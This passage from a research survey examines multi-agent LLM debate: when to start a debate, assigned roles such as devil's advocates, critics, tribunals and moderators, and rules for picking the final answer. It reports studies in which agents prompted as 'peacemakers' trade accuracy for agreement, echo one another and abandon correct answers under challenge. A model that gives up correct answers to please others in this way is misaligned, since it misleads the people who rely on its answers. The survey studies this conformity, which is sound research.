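Results with other agents were mixed. With Qwen2.5-14B agents, the moderator beat majority vote by at most 1.2 points on any benchmark. With Qwen3-30B agents, it raised the MATH500 score from 30.4% to 59.6%. That gain looks suspicious, because a single Qwen3-30B agent reasoning step by step scored only 37.8%, while the older and smaller Qwen2.5-14B scored 44.0%. Length limits or unreadable answers may have lowered the Qwen3-30B agents' scores, and a moderator that writes answers in the required format would then recover some of the lost points.

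### Deciding whether to debate at all

Confidence gating, used in Eo and colleagues' DOWN ("Debate Only When Necessary"), opens a debate only when confidence in the first answer is low. This saves computation if confident answers are usually right. It raises accuracy only if debate corrects more errors than it introduces on the selected questions.

In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) tested whether signals that take little compute can find such questions. They compared a single answer, a vote over three answers, and a debate in which two agents answered and had two exchanges before a judge decided. Each method could generate up to 960 tokens per question, but actual use differed widely. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, Llama-3.1-8B typically wrote 26 tokens for the vote and 518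 for the debate.

On 300 MuSiQue questions, Llama scored 39.7% with one answer, 40.3% with the vote and 43.7% with debate. Ministral-3-8B scored 48.3%, 49.0% and 47.0%. A perfect selector, which picks a method with the right answer whenever there is one, would have reached 57.7% for Llama and 62.7% for Ministral, about 14 points above the best single method for each model. No real gate could capture all of that gain, because some of it is luck, and even repeated runs of one method would be right on somewhat different questions.

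The cheapest signal is how far the three votes agree.

| Votes before the debate | Llama: questions | Llama: debate helped / hurt | Ministral: questions | Ministral: debate helped / hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 127 | 17 / 18 | 98 | 5 / 8 |
| Two agree | 99 | 14 / 17 | 109 | 8 / 16 |
| All three differ | 74 | 16 / 2 | 93 | 14 / 9 |

Debate helped more than it hurt only when all three answers differed. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi conclude that disagreement identifies questions where debate is safe, but misses most of the questions where it is useful. Of the 47 debates that helped Llama, 17 followed a unanimous wrong vote and 14 followed a two-to-one split. Their abstract describes all 31 (66%) as unanimous, but by their own counts only 17 (36%) were.

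Debate was "safe" when all three answers differed mostly because the vote was rarely right, so there were few right answers to lose. Llama's vote was right on only about 12 of 74 such questions, so debate could spoil at most 12. Ministral's vote was right on about 18 of 93, and debate overturned half of those. Debate was therefore not consistently less likely to overturn a right answer in these cases than in others.

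A gate that started a debate only when all three answers differed scored 45.0% with Llama and 50.7% with Ministral, 1.3 and 1.7 points above the best single method. Both differences could be due to chance (95% intervals −3.7 to 5.3 and −1.7 to 4.0). The gate more clearly reduced the number of model calls, with Llama needing about 4.7 per question, compared with seven for always debating. Classifiers that also used the length of the question and its passages did no better, although 300 questions are few for training them.

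Unanimous errors are the hardest to find, because a unanimous vote looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong. How common they are depends on the group and the questions. Llama's unanimous votes on MuSiQue were right only 52% of the time, while the three different models were right roughly 95% of the time when they agreed in round 1 on MMLU-Pro. A gate that skips debate whenever the first answers agree would work well for the three models on MMLU-Pro but miss many of Llama's errors on MuSiQue.

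Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi also asked Llama to give one reason why each unanimous answer might be wrong, then decide whether to change or keep it. Llama changed all 127 answers, including the 66 that were right. It may have changed them because they were challenged, or only because the prompt asked for a fault. Either way, the replies were useless for choosing which questions to debate.

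## Assigned roles: advocates, critics, personas and moderators

A role is an instruction that tells an agent what to argue, what to do, who to be or how to run the debate. For example, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi gave Llama a role when they told it to find fault with its unanimous answers. Papers use the word "role" for all of these instructions, although they change different parts of the procedure.

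| Kind of role | What the instruction fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned position | the answer the agent starts from or has to defend | an advocate who must argue that a claim is false |
| Assigned task | what the agent's message has to contain | a critic who lists errors, or a verifier who checks quotations |
| Assigned identity (persona) | who the agent is supposed to be | a doctor, or a member of the public |
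| Procedural authority | who speaks, what the others read, or when the debate ends | a moderator |

Positions, tasks and personas change only the function $F_i$ in the update step, but a moderator can also change the network, the speaking order or the number of exchanges. A single prompt can combine several kinds of role, for example by telling a model to act as a strict senior engineer and reject weak designs.

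A debate with roles may use more model calls than one without them, and its prompts are usually longer and more demanding. If accuracy rises, the roles, the extra calls or the more detailed prompts could be responsible. To separate these effects, researchers need to compare the debate with a vote that has the same compute budget and with a control group that has equally detailed prompts but no roles.

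### Told to disagree, or actually disagreeing

An agent's disagreement is evidence that the current answer is wrong if the agent worked through the question and got a different result. A devil's advocate argues against the answer because it was prompted to, so its disagreement is not evidence, even though its message can look identical to the other agent's.

Suppose the majority's answer to a yes-or-no question is right with probability 0.8. Another agent, which is right 70% of the time and whose errors are independent of the group's, disagrees. It would do so 30% of the time if the majority were right and 70% of the time if the majority were wrong. The probability that the majority is right therefore falls to

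$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63.$$

A devil's advocate disagrees in both cases, so the probability stays at 0.8.

The devil's advocate can still point out a real mistake, which the other debaters can check. Its objections can also show how easily the group gives up an answer, but this doesn't help identify the correct answer if the group gives up right answers as easily as wrong ones.

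Some prompts require a model to criticize without assigning it a position. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), the training prompt includes a solution that differs from the model's own and requires the model to list the conflicts and criticize them step by step. The model must then change its own answer if it was wrong and defend it otherwise.

### Early experiments on opposition and personas

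Liang and colleagues (2023) assigned opposing sides to two agents and had a third manage the debate and choose the answer. They wanted to stop a model from keeping a wrong answer once it had become confident in it. They also varied how much disagreement the prompts required, and moderate disagreement worked better than disagreement on every point.

ChatEval, also from 2023, tested personas in debates about which of two chatbot replies was better. Agents with different personas, such as a critic and a member of the general public, matched human ratings more often than agents that all had the same role description. The debates were the same size, so extra model calls can't explain the difference. But varied personas may help only by making the agents' first answers less alike, in which case a vote without debate could benefit just as much.

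Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Be Going MAD?*, told agents what percentage of the time to agree with one another. Debate did not reliably beat self-consistency in their tests, and its results depended heavily on settings such as the agreement percentage. On medical exam questions, telling agents to agree a high percentage of the time greatly improved a debate modelled on Liang's. In that design, one agent must oppose the other even when the other is right, so the gain may have come mostly from weakening a harmful role.

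Liang and colleagues chose tasks in which the intuitive first answer is often wrong. Opposition can correct more errors in these tasks than in exams where the first answer is usually right, which may be why the two teams found different levels of agreement useful.

### The same debate with and without imposed positions

In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) tested assigned positions more directly. Four copies of Llama 3 70B debate whether a summary is faithful, meaning that the source document supports it. The debate lasts up to three rounds and ends early if all four agree. If they never agree, judges decide.

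In one version, two agents start with the assigned view that the summary is faithful and the other two with the view that it is not, regardless of what they would have concluded themselves. Each argues for its assigned view at first but may change sides later. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful summaries and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%.

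| Method | MeetingBank | MediaSum | CNN | XSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 68.2% | 56.2% | 60.2% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Self-consistency | 69.1% | 61.1% | 62.6% | 68.9% | 65.4% |
| Debate, no imposed positions | 69.1% | 63.1% | 60.3% | 70.2% | 65.7% |
| Debate, imposed positions | 75.1% | 66.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 70.9% |

Debate without assigned positions was about as accurate as self-consistency. Assigning positions raised accuracy by five points on average and improved it on all four sets of summaries (two of meetings and interviews, two of news articles). This is some of the best evidence for assigning positions, but the gain has two other possible explanations.

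The debates with imposed positions may have run for more rounds, and so used more model calls, because agents that start on opposite sides probably take longer to agree.

The other possible explanation is that the prompt made the agents more suspicious. Koupaee and colleagues observe that a model can often find an error once it is told that a summary is unfaithful. Their debate with imposed positions missed fewer errors but wrongly rejected faithful summaries more often. On CNN, its balanced accuracy was 4.3 points higher than self-consistency's, but both agreed equally well with human labels (0.34 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). Comparing the debate with a vote among agents that have the same imposed positions but don't exchange messages would show how much the debate itself contributed.

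Imposed positions also suit this task unusually well because it has only two possible answers, so half of the agents can start on each. On an arithmetic problem, the designer would first need a list of plausible answers, which might not include the right one.

### Peacemakers and troublemakers

Roles can also control how readily agents give in. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, wrote eight prompts ranging from the "troublemaker" at level 1 to the "peacemaker" at level 8. The peacemaker prompt instructs an agent to please the other agents even at the expense of accuracy, while the troublemaker prompt instructs it to put accuracy and honesty first, even if that means disagreeing. The troublemaker can therefore agree with an answer it considers right, unlike a devil's advocate.

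Yao and colleagues tried every combination of levels in groups of two or three agents, using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B. The tests used 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and the roughly 1,200 questions in the CommonsenseQA validation set. These are the results for two agents on CommonsenseQA:

| Group | Worst mixture | No role prompts | Best mixture | Better model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen agents | 82.0% (two peacemakers) | 83.6% | 83.9% | 85.5% |
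| One Qwen, one Llama | 79.0% | 81.0% | 82.1% (two troublemakers) | 85.5% |

Even the best mixtures scored lower than Qwen alone. The gap between best and worst was larger on MMLU-Pro, reaching 5.9 points for the mixed pair.

The paper recommends combining peacemakers with troublemakers. This fits its CommonsenseQA debates between two Qwen agents and one Llama agent, where the best group had one peacemaker and two troublemakers. But the best mixed-model pair on the same questions had two troublemakers, so the results don't point to one mixture that works everywhere.

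The best mixtures probably owe some of their lead to luck, because Yao and colleagues chose them from up to 81 combinations and reported their scores on the same questions. For two Qwen agents, the best mixture answered only about three more questions correctly than the debate without role prompts. The harm from peacemakers is easier to believe, because it follows a clear pattern across many combinations and their prompt explicitly permits them to sacrifice accuracy.

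Every mixture of a given size used the same number of agents and rounds, so any real difference between them must come from the prompts. The comparison helps in avoiding bad prompts, but it doesn't show that a debate needs specialized roles. Instructing every agent to be accurate and honest might be enough.

Yao and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini rate how much each agent echoed the others. These ratings correlated strongly (0.90) with how often agents gave up correct positions. Part of that correlation comes from the rating method, because the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their responses to match others.

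### Advocates and auditors on fixed evidence

More elaborate systems divide the work among several roles. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared such a system with a vote and with larger models on 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed. Every method received the same passages for each claim and could not search for more, so adding roles could help only by improving how the passages were judged.

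Their system, called the Tribunal, has three roles that affect the verdict:

- The Advocate proposes findings that support or refute the claim, each with a quotation.
- The Challenger looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications without seeing the Advocate's work.
- The Auditor judges what each quotation establishes without knowing who proposed it or what it was meant to prove.

A program checks that the quotations are real and admits a finding only if the Auditor reads it the same way as its proposer. It then works out the verdict from the admitted findings, or abstains if there are none. Because the roles never reply to one another, this setup tests dividing the work rather than exchanging arguments.

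| Method | Correct verdicts (of 300) | Model calls per claim | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3.5-9B judge | 186 | 1.1 | 3,754 |
| Vote over five readings by the 9B judge | 196 | 5.5 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal, 9B in every role | 164 | 3.7 | 17,244 |
| 9B judge, overruled whenever the Tribunal reaches a verdict | 195 | 4.8 | 21,000 |
| One Qwen3.5-27B judge | 156 | 1.1 | 3,824 |
| Tribunal, 27B in every role | 156 | 3.6 | 16,709 |

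On its own, the Tribunal did worse than the single judge and 10.7 percentage points worse than the vote (95% interval 5.3 to 16.0). When it gave a verdict, it was about as reliable as the judge (78% correct against 75%), but it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the judge got right. Pavlíček and colleagues counted each abstention as a verdict of "not enough information", which could still be correct.

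Using the Tribunal to overrule the judge raised the score by three points, but so did asking the judge five times and taking a vote. Extra model calls are therefore enough to explain the gain. The Tribunal also records the quotations that support each verdict, which may be useful for other reasons.

The larger judge did worse mainly because it more often labelled the evidence insufficient. Pavlíček and colleagues developed their prompts with the 9B model, which may have disadvantaged the 27B model.

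They also gave different models to different roles. When two Tribunals had the same Auditor model, they reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims, whichever models proposed the findings. When they had the same proposers but Auditors of different sizes, agreement fell to between 72% and 75%. The Auditor matters most because the program lets it veto any finding, so the Tribunal is in effect a second judge that reads quotations one at a time.

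Separate roles don't prevent shared mistakes. In one test, Pavlíček and colleagues used the same 9B model as Advocate, Challenger and Auditor, and removed the evidence relevant to the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. One of the remaining passages, about an unrelated story, mentioned a prank website called React 365. The Advocate and the Challenger both quoted it as refuting the claim, and the Auditor agreed. When a 27B model was the Auditor instead, it rejected the quotation.

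### Reviewers and leaders in software design

*LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (Kanamarlapudi and K, 2026) tries to separate three factors: authority (one leader or several), roles (identical or specialized) and dynamics (cooperative or adversarial). It tests 12 arrangements on eight design tasks, from a URL shortener to a collaborative editor. It reports 520 runs, but 12 arrangements run five times on each of eight tasks would make 480.

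Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the designs, and two Claude models and GPT-OSS-120B scored them from 1 to 5 on 12 criteria. The scores below are averages that give each Claude model twice the weight of GPT-OSS-120B.

| Arrangement | Score | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Strict architect who demands rewrites, up to five rounds | 4.64 | $0.43 |
| Reviewer that runs a different model (GPT-OSS-120B) | 4.61 | $0.27 |
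| Three agents take turns as leader | 4.60 | $0.54 |
| Specialists in security, scalability and reliability | 4.55 | $0.18 |
| One agent, one draft | 4.51 | $0.08 |
| One agent revises its own draft for three rounds | 4.50 | $0.33 |
| Reviewer that runs the same model | 4.49 | $0.42 |
| Adversarial reviewer who accepts or rejects | 4.43 | $0.20 |
| Debate with a judge | 4.35 | $0.15 |

The other three arrangements merged separately written designs and scored between 3.66 and 4.33. The merging agent condensed three long designs into one short document and lost much of their content.

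Of the two adversarial reviewers, the strict architect scored 0.21 points higher than the one that simply accepted or rejected designs. Kanamarlapudi and K attribute the whole difference to the wording of the reviewer's prompt, but in the strict architect's arrangement the designer was also told to rewrite rejected sections from scratch instead of patching them. That arrangement also cost about twice as much per run. The instruction to rewrite or the extra work could therefore explain the gain without any benefit from opposition.

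Authority also changed along with other factors. The rotating leaders ran two different models, and each round had its own topic. They scored almost the same as a fixed leader with a reviewer running the other model, so the experiment shows no separate benefit from sharing authority. The three specialists scored 0.06 points higher than a single reviewer running the same model, but their number may explain the difference.

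The top ranking is less secure than the paper suggests. According to the text, all three scoring models ranked the strict architect first, but in the individual scores only Claude Opus 4.6 did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked it second and GPT-OSS-120B ranked it fourth. Excluding the three merging arrangements, the choice of arrangement explained only 14.5% of the variation in scores. No human experts rated the designs and nobody built the software, so the scores reflect only how other language models rated the documents.

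### Critics trained for their role

Roles can also come from training. In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as generators and critics. In one exchange, three generators independently answer a maths question, then three critics read their solutions and give new answers. The final score is the three critics' average accuracy, with no vote.

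Training uses GRPO, the same method that Hu, Wan and colleagues used for their moderator. Leaving aside a smaller reward for short answers, a generator earns 2 points for a right answer and none for a wrong one. For critics, the program subtracts a baseline that depends on the generators:

$$A = 2(r-g)$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the critic is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $g$ is the share of generators that are right. If every generator is wrong, the critic gets +2 for being right and 0 for being wrong. If every generator is right, the critic gets 0 for being right and −2 for being wrong.

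Pulici and colleagues intend this to reward critics for correcting generators instead of copying them. But a right answer always earns two points more than a wrong one, whatever the generators did. In this type of basic reinforcement learning, subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the agent's own answer doesn't change the average update, so the baseline may affect the noise in training more than what the critics learn.

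The table gives average accuracy on five sets of maths problems. All four groups use versions of the same original model, and the versions in the last two groups received further training that did not involve roles.

| Agents | Alone | After one exchange | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model in every role | 36.1% | 39.9% | 3.8 points |
| Trained generators and critics | 36.7% | 41.9% | 5.2 points |
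| STILL-3-LoRA in every role | 36.3% | 41.3% | 5.0 points |
| DeepScaleR in every role | 39.3% | 44.3% | 5.0 points |

The trained agents beat copies of the original model by two points after the exchange (95% interval 1.0 to 3.0). Both groups made six calls per question, so additional calls can't explain the lead, but general maths training might. STILL-3-LoRA gained almost as much from the exchange without any role training, and its final score did not differ significantly from that of the trained generators and critics. DeepScaleR, trained on much more data, scored higher than both.

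Removing the special baseline from the critics' training lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. Pulici and colleagues also point out that their critics corrected the generators on 19.6% of questions, the highest rate of any model tested, compared with 18.5% for the original model. But Open-RS2, another version of the model, reached 19.3% and still had lower final accuracy than the original. The correction rate leaves out cases where critics turn a right answer into a wrong one.

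Pulici and colleagues did not compare their system with a vote at a matched budget. Their single-round control averages the accuracy of individual generators, so it doesn't measure how accurate a vote among them would have been. They also did not test the trained generators as critics, which would have shown whether training for that role mattered.

### Little direct evidence on moderators

There is much less evidence about moderators than about debaters, partly because many agents called moderators are really judges. In some of their debates, Yao and colleagues called an agent a moderator in the prompt, but its only job was to choose one of the debaters' answers. Making that agent more or less agreeable hardly changed accuracy.

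The same is true of DebateCV, a fact-checking system that Pavlíček and colleagues describe. Its moderator reads two opposing cases and gives the verdict. Without training, it tends towards neutral verdicts even when the evidence is decisive. This is a weakness in judging, so it isn't evidence of how well a moderator can steer a discussion.

Hu, Wan and colleagues trained a moderator that controlled when the debate stopped and chose the answer. Nearly all of its benefit came from choosing the answer.

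*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) studies the effect of authority by comparing groups with a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no leader. All 365 runs use Claude Sonnet 4.5. About half are discussions of ethical dilemmas, which are better suited to studying how authority changes behaviour than whether it makes answers more accurate.

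None of these experiments adds a moderator to an otherwise unchanged debate and measures the effect on accuracy. A direct test would keep the debaters, the number of exchanges and the final vote the same, and add a moderator that only assigns turns or summarizes. Because the moderator uses extra model calls, the control group should get the same number, for example through an additional debater.

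## How the final answer is chosen: votes, consensus, judges and summarizers

In the standard procedure, a program chooses the group's answer by counting identical answers. Under other rules, the agents evaluate one another's solutions, or a judge or summarizer decides.

Counting answers and asking agents to vote can give different results. Suppose two of three agents answer 39 with different reasoning and the third answers 45. A program that counts answers returns 39. If the agents instead vote on the three written solutions and each votes for its own, the result is a three-way tie. But voting lets an agent choose a solution it finds better than its own.

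| Rule | What each agent supplies | What becomes the group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | one answer, or a vote for one solution | the option with the most votes, even if fewer than half |
| Ranked voting | an order from best to worst | the option with the best total rank (a Borda count) |
| Approval voting | a list of all the options it accepts | the option on the most lists |
| Cumulative voting | a fixed number of points, divided among the options | the option with the most points |
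| Confidence-weighted voting | one answer and a confidence score | the answer with the largest total weight |
| Consensus protocol | a statement that it agrees or disagrees | the answer that a set share of agents accepts |
| Judge | only its debate messages | the answer that the judge picks |
| Summarizer | only its debate messages | an answer that the summarizer writes from them |

### One set of preferences, three winners

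Five agents consider the answers A, B and C. Two rank them A, C, B, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. Counting first choices gives A and B two votes each and C one, so A and B tie. A Borda count gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place:

$$A = 2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5, \qquad B = 2\cdot 2 = 4, \qquad C = 2 + 4\cdot 1 = 6.$$

C wins, although only one agent ranks it first. It also wins under approval voting if each agent approves its top two answers, with five approvals to A's three and B's two.

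When two of five agents support A, two support B and one supports C, the result depends on the decision rule. Cumulative voting can elect A. If the supporters of A and B each give 8 of their 10 points to their first choice and 2 to C, and C's supporter gives 6 to C and 4 to A, the totals are 20 for A, 16 for B and 14 for C. Confidence weighting can elect B. If B's supporters each report a confidence of 0.9, A's supporters 0.6 and C's supporter 0.7, the totals are 1.8 for B, 1.2 for A and 0.7 for C. A majority consensus protocol would return no answer yet, because no answer has the support of more than half the agents.

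Since only one answer is correct, a ranking helps only if the agents' second choices contain useful information. The Borda count picks C whether it is the right answer that four agents nearly reached or a plausible wrong answer that none of them could rule out.

Confidence weighting replaces each vote with a weight $w_i$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,y_i = a} w_i.$$

Giving every agent's vote equal weight produces a majority vote. Unequal weights make sense when some agents are more reliable on a question. For example, one agent that is right 90% of the time might disagree with two agents that are each right 70% of the time, on a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, the single agent is right with probability 0.62, so its answer should win. If that agent is actually right only 80% of the time, the probability falls to 0.42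 and the other two agents' answer should win. Weighted voting can therefore be less accurate than majority voting when an agent's confidence is overstated.

Chen, Saha and Bansal used confidence weighting in ReConcile, a 2023 system in which different models revise their answers until all agree. ReConcile clearly outscored its baselines, but Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, points out that mixing models also gives the group more knowledge. The gain therefore cannot be credited to the weights alone.

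In the same master's thesis, Kaesberg gave voters confidence scores for each solution. The scores came from asking the agents, from the probabilities of the words they generated, or from how little their answers changed between rounds. None made a measurable difference on four datasets. Naming each solution's author, adding passages from Wikipedia, or showing the full discussion didn't help either. These tests show that voters made little use of the extra information, but they don't show whether a program should use the scores as weights.

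### Seven rules on six datasets

Kaesberg and colleagues compared four voting rules and three consensus thresholds while keeping the models, prompts and questions the same. Three copies of Llama 3 8B with expert personas took turns speaking. In the voting conditions, they debated for three rounds, wrote final solutions and voted. A tie led to another round, up to a limit of five rounds. In the consensus conditions, each agent said whether it agreed with the previous message, and the debate ended when enough agents agreed.

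The tests used 152 to 375 questions per dataset, with three runs. The table adds results for Llama 3 70B, along with the hardest MATH problems and a judge, both from Kaesberg's thesis. Each cell gives the 8B score, then the 70B score.

| Dataset | One agent, step by step | Voting | Consensus | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 / 75.5 | 51.7 / 73.8 | 54.0 / 72.7 | 53.7 / 72.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 / 60.8 | 31.1 / 54.6 | 36.0 / 57.2 | 33.5 / 58.0 |
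| GPQA | 29.9 / 45.9 | 29.7 / 44.6 | 31.0 / 45.2 | 27.6 / 42.9 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 / 78.2 | 58.6 / 80.5 | 58.4 / 79.5 | 53.7 / 82.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53.8 / 68.0 | 56.7 / 69.9 | 43.6 / 56.4 | 57.2 / 65.7 |
| MuSR | 29.5 / 66.8 | 54.8 / 59.6 | 28.4 / 60.9 | 59.3 / 64.2 |
| Hardest MATH problems | 8.7 / 26.7 | 8.4 / 12.0 | 9.7 / 23.2 | 9.2 / 19.2 |

MuSR contains long murder mysteries. SQuAD 2.0 contains questions about passages, including some questions that the passages do not answer. Its score measures word overlap with a reference answer, while all other scores are percentages of correct answers. The voting column averages simple, ranked and cumulative voting.

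With the 8B model, consensus beat voting on all three knowledge tests, by 2.3 points on MMLU, 4.9 on MMLU-Pro and 1.3 on GPQA. Voting led by 26.4 points on MuSR and 13.1 on SQuAD, but only 0.2 on StrategyQA. Kaesberg and colleagues therefore recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks.

In a group of three, two agreeing agents make up 66.7%, which passes both the 50% and the 66% threshold, so those two consensus rules are the same rule. On MMLU, their debates ended after almost the same number of rounds. Yet they scored 59.9% and 56.4% on StrategyQA with the 8B model, and 58.2 and 54.3 on SQuAD with the 70B model. Scores vary this much by chance, so gaps of one or two points between other rules are weak evidence. The lead of consensus over voting on MMLU-Pro is more convincing, because every consensus rule beat every voting rule with both models. On MMLU, voting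 was slightly ahead with the 70B model.

Approval voting failed because the agents tended to approve most of the solutions, which left 59% of the MMLU debates still tied at the five-round limit. The program then used the first agent's solution, so most of the MMLU answers weren't chosen by vote.

Debates also ran longer with voting, averaging 3.38 rounds compared with 1.42 for consensus. The comparison therefore covers the stopping rule as well as the aggregation rule. Taking a vote when each consensus debate ended would separate their effects. Kaesberg estimates that voting took about 15 times as long to run as one agent reasoning step by step, and consensus about five times, although these times include waiting in a queue.

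### Two datasets behind the claim about reasoning

The paper's headline figure for reasoning tasks, a 13.2-point advantage for voting, is the average of the gaps on MuSR, SQuAD and StrategyQA. Almost all of that advantage comes from MuSR and SQuAD, since the gap on StrategyQA is only 0.2 points.

On MuSR, the 8B model had trouble following the prompt, both alone and under consensus. The mysteries have two suspects, so guessing would score about 50%. Consensus scored 28.4%, which suggests many of its answers were unusable, while voting scored only slightly above chance. The 70B model could follow the prompt, and with it consensus led by 1.3 points.

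The gap on SQuAD is harder to dismiss because it was just as large with the 70B model. But with the 8B model, consensus did better than voting on questions the passage did not answer, and much worse on the rest. Agents that were too quick to decide there was no answer would produce this pattern, even if their reasoning were no worse.

How the program obtains the final answer may also matter. A consensus debate ends with an agent agreeing, and the program then prompts an agent to extract the solution from its latest response, or to copy the response if it contains no solution. The final answer could therefore be a sentence of agreement instead of a short answer, which would score badly on word overlap.

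In maths, however, the 70B model scored 23.2% with consensus and 12.0% with voting, which is less than half of the single agent's 26.7%. A loss that large may come from a fault in the longer procedure, but it hardly supports voting as the better rule for reasoning. With this model, voting beat consensus on two of the four reasoning tests and trailed it on the other two. A summary box in the thesis also reverses the claim, with voting better for knowledge and consensus better for logic.

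### Writing independent drafts first

In these debates, the first agent proposed a solution and the others mostly refined it. Kaesberg and colleagues therefore used StrategyQA to test ways of getting more varied answers for the final decision. They measured how similar the agents' final answers were on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

| Procedure | Similarity of final answers | Average accuracy |
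|---|---|---|
| Agents take turns and build on the first draft | 0.888 | 58.3% |
| Every agent drafts an answer before the discussion | 0.870 | 62.8% |
| Independent drafts, then agents see only the previous round's solutions | 0.845 | 65.7% |
| Agents take turns and must criticize | 0.843 | 59.4% |
| Agents share their reasoning but not their final answers | 0.916 | 51.9% |

Independent drafting, the remedy suggested by the results on speaking order, raised accuracy by 4.5 points, although the paper's text gives the gain as 3.3.

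The best procedure, Collective Improvement, is almost the same as the standard simultaneous debate of Du and colleagues, so its 7.4-point gain is also evidence against taking turns. However, the experiments did not include a vote over the first drafts, so the later discussion may have added nothing to what the drafts provided.

More varied answers alone did not guarantee a large gain. Agents told to criticize gave answers as varied as those in the best procedure but gained only 1.1 points, perhaps because the instruction made them object to good answers too. Hiding final answers made the answers more alike and lowered accuracy.

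### Consensus and voting on legal questions

*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026; a different team from Nguyen, Gupta and Le) tested the same choice on Japanese law. Each question gives an article of law and a statement, and the agents decide whether the article supports the statement. For example, one article allows an adult ward's legal acts to be cancelled, except for everyday purchases, so it does not support the statement that a guardian may cancel the ward's purchase of daily necessities.

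Three agents with expert personas either debated until they agreed, or debated for a fixed number of rounds, such as three, and then ranked the solutions. The consensus rule required unanimity but accepted agreement between two of the three agents at the time limit. The table averages the results over three years of questions, 264 in all.

| Model | Vote over three independent answers | Consensus | Ranked voting after debate |
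|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Consensus did better with the two larger models, and voting did better with the two 8B models. In their legal study, Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to larger models being able to check each other's arguments, while smaller ones give in too easily. The pattern never reversed in any year, though some years were tied. Voting's lead with Llama came almost entirely from one year, when voting scored 65.1% and consensus 54.1%.

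Two models on each side are too few to establish an effect of size. Qwen3-30B-A3B also uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each word, so by that measure it is smaller than the 8B models. Leads of two to four points amount to six to eleven questions. As in Kaesberg and colleagues' tests, the consensus debates could end earlier than the voting debates.

The two studies' results also differ for small models. Kaesberg and colleagues found that consensus did better than voting on knowledge questions with an 8B Llama model, but in the legal study voting did better with a closely related model. So far, neither task type nor model size is a dependable basis for choosing between the rules.

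For two of the four models, a plain vote over independent answers beat both kinds of debate. The vote was also weaker than it could have been, because it used only three answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how much a model's answers vary, and voting can correct few errors when the answers are nearly identical.

### What a judge knows without the debate

A judge can improve a debate's final answer by assessing the arguments well, or by already knowing the answer. A fair test therefore also has to give the judge the question without the debate.

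In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025), two different models of 7 to 9 billion parameters read a short story set in one of 75 countries, along with a relevant local norm. They decided whether the characters had followed the norm, broken it, or neither. Each model answered, commented on the other's answer and answered again. If they still disagreed, Gemma-2-27B, a larger model, read the debate and decided.

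| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Small models alone | 63.5 to 70.7% |
| Debate with a judge, average of 21 pairs | 76.3% |
| Debate with a judge, best pair | 79.7% |
| The judge model alone | 79.2% |
| The judge model alone, after reviewing its own answer | 80.1% |

Debate with a judge scored much higher than the small models, but the judge alone scored higher than the average debate. The best of the 21 pairs beat the judge alone by half a point, or about 13 of the 2,600 stories, and a lead of that size is likely when one picks the best of so many pairs. In another version, agents could review their own answers instead of commenting, and the best pair reached 80.4%, 0.3 points more than the judge reviewing its own answer.

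Reading each other's comments raised the small models' average accuracy from about 67% to 71.7%. Choosing one of the two agents' answers at random when they disagreed would also have averaged 71.7%, so the judge's decisions added almost five points. But the judge could not correct a pair that agreed on a wrong answer, which probably explains why the whole system scored below the judge alone.

Asking the 27B model directly would have been about as accurate as using debate. Ki and colleagues also found that debate gave slightly more even results across cultures. With debate, each cultural group's accuracy averaged 97.2% of the accuracy for English-speaking countries, compared with 96.4% for the judge alone.

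In Kaesberg's thesis, the judge was another copy of the debaters' own model, so it brought no extra knowledge. It read the three final solutions and wrote a new answer. Voting and judging usually both followed three rounds of debate, so comparing them is cleaner than comparing voting with consensus. The judge scored higher than the voting average in nine of the 14 combinations of model and dataset. Its scores ranged from 7.2 points above the voting average, on maths, to 4.9 points below it, on StrategyQA.

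### Judges that know less than the debaters

Judges are more useful when they lack information that the debaters have. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for opposing answers about a story that the judge could not read. Debate raised model judges' accuracy from 48% to 76% and human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%. The judges' own knowledge cannot explain these gains. But longer debates did not always help, and weaker judge models lost accuracy after two rounds.

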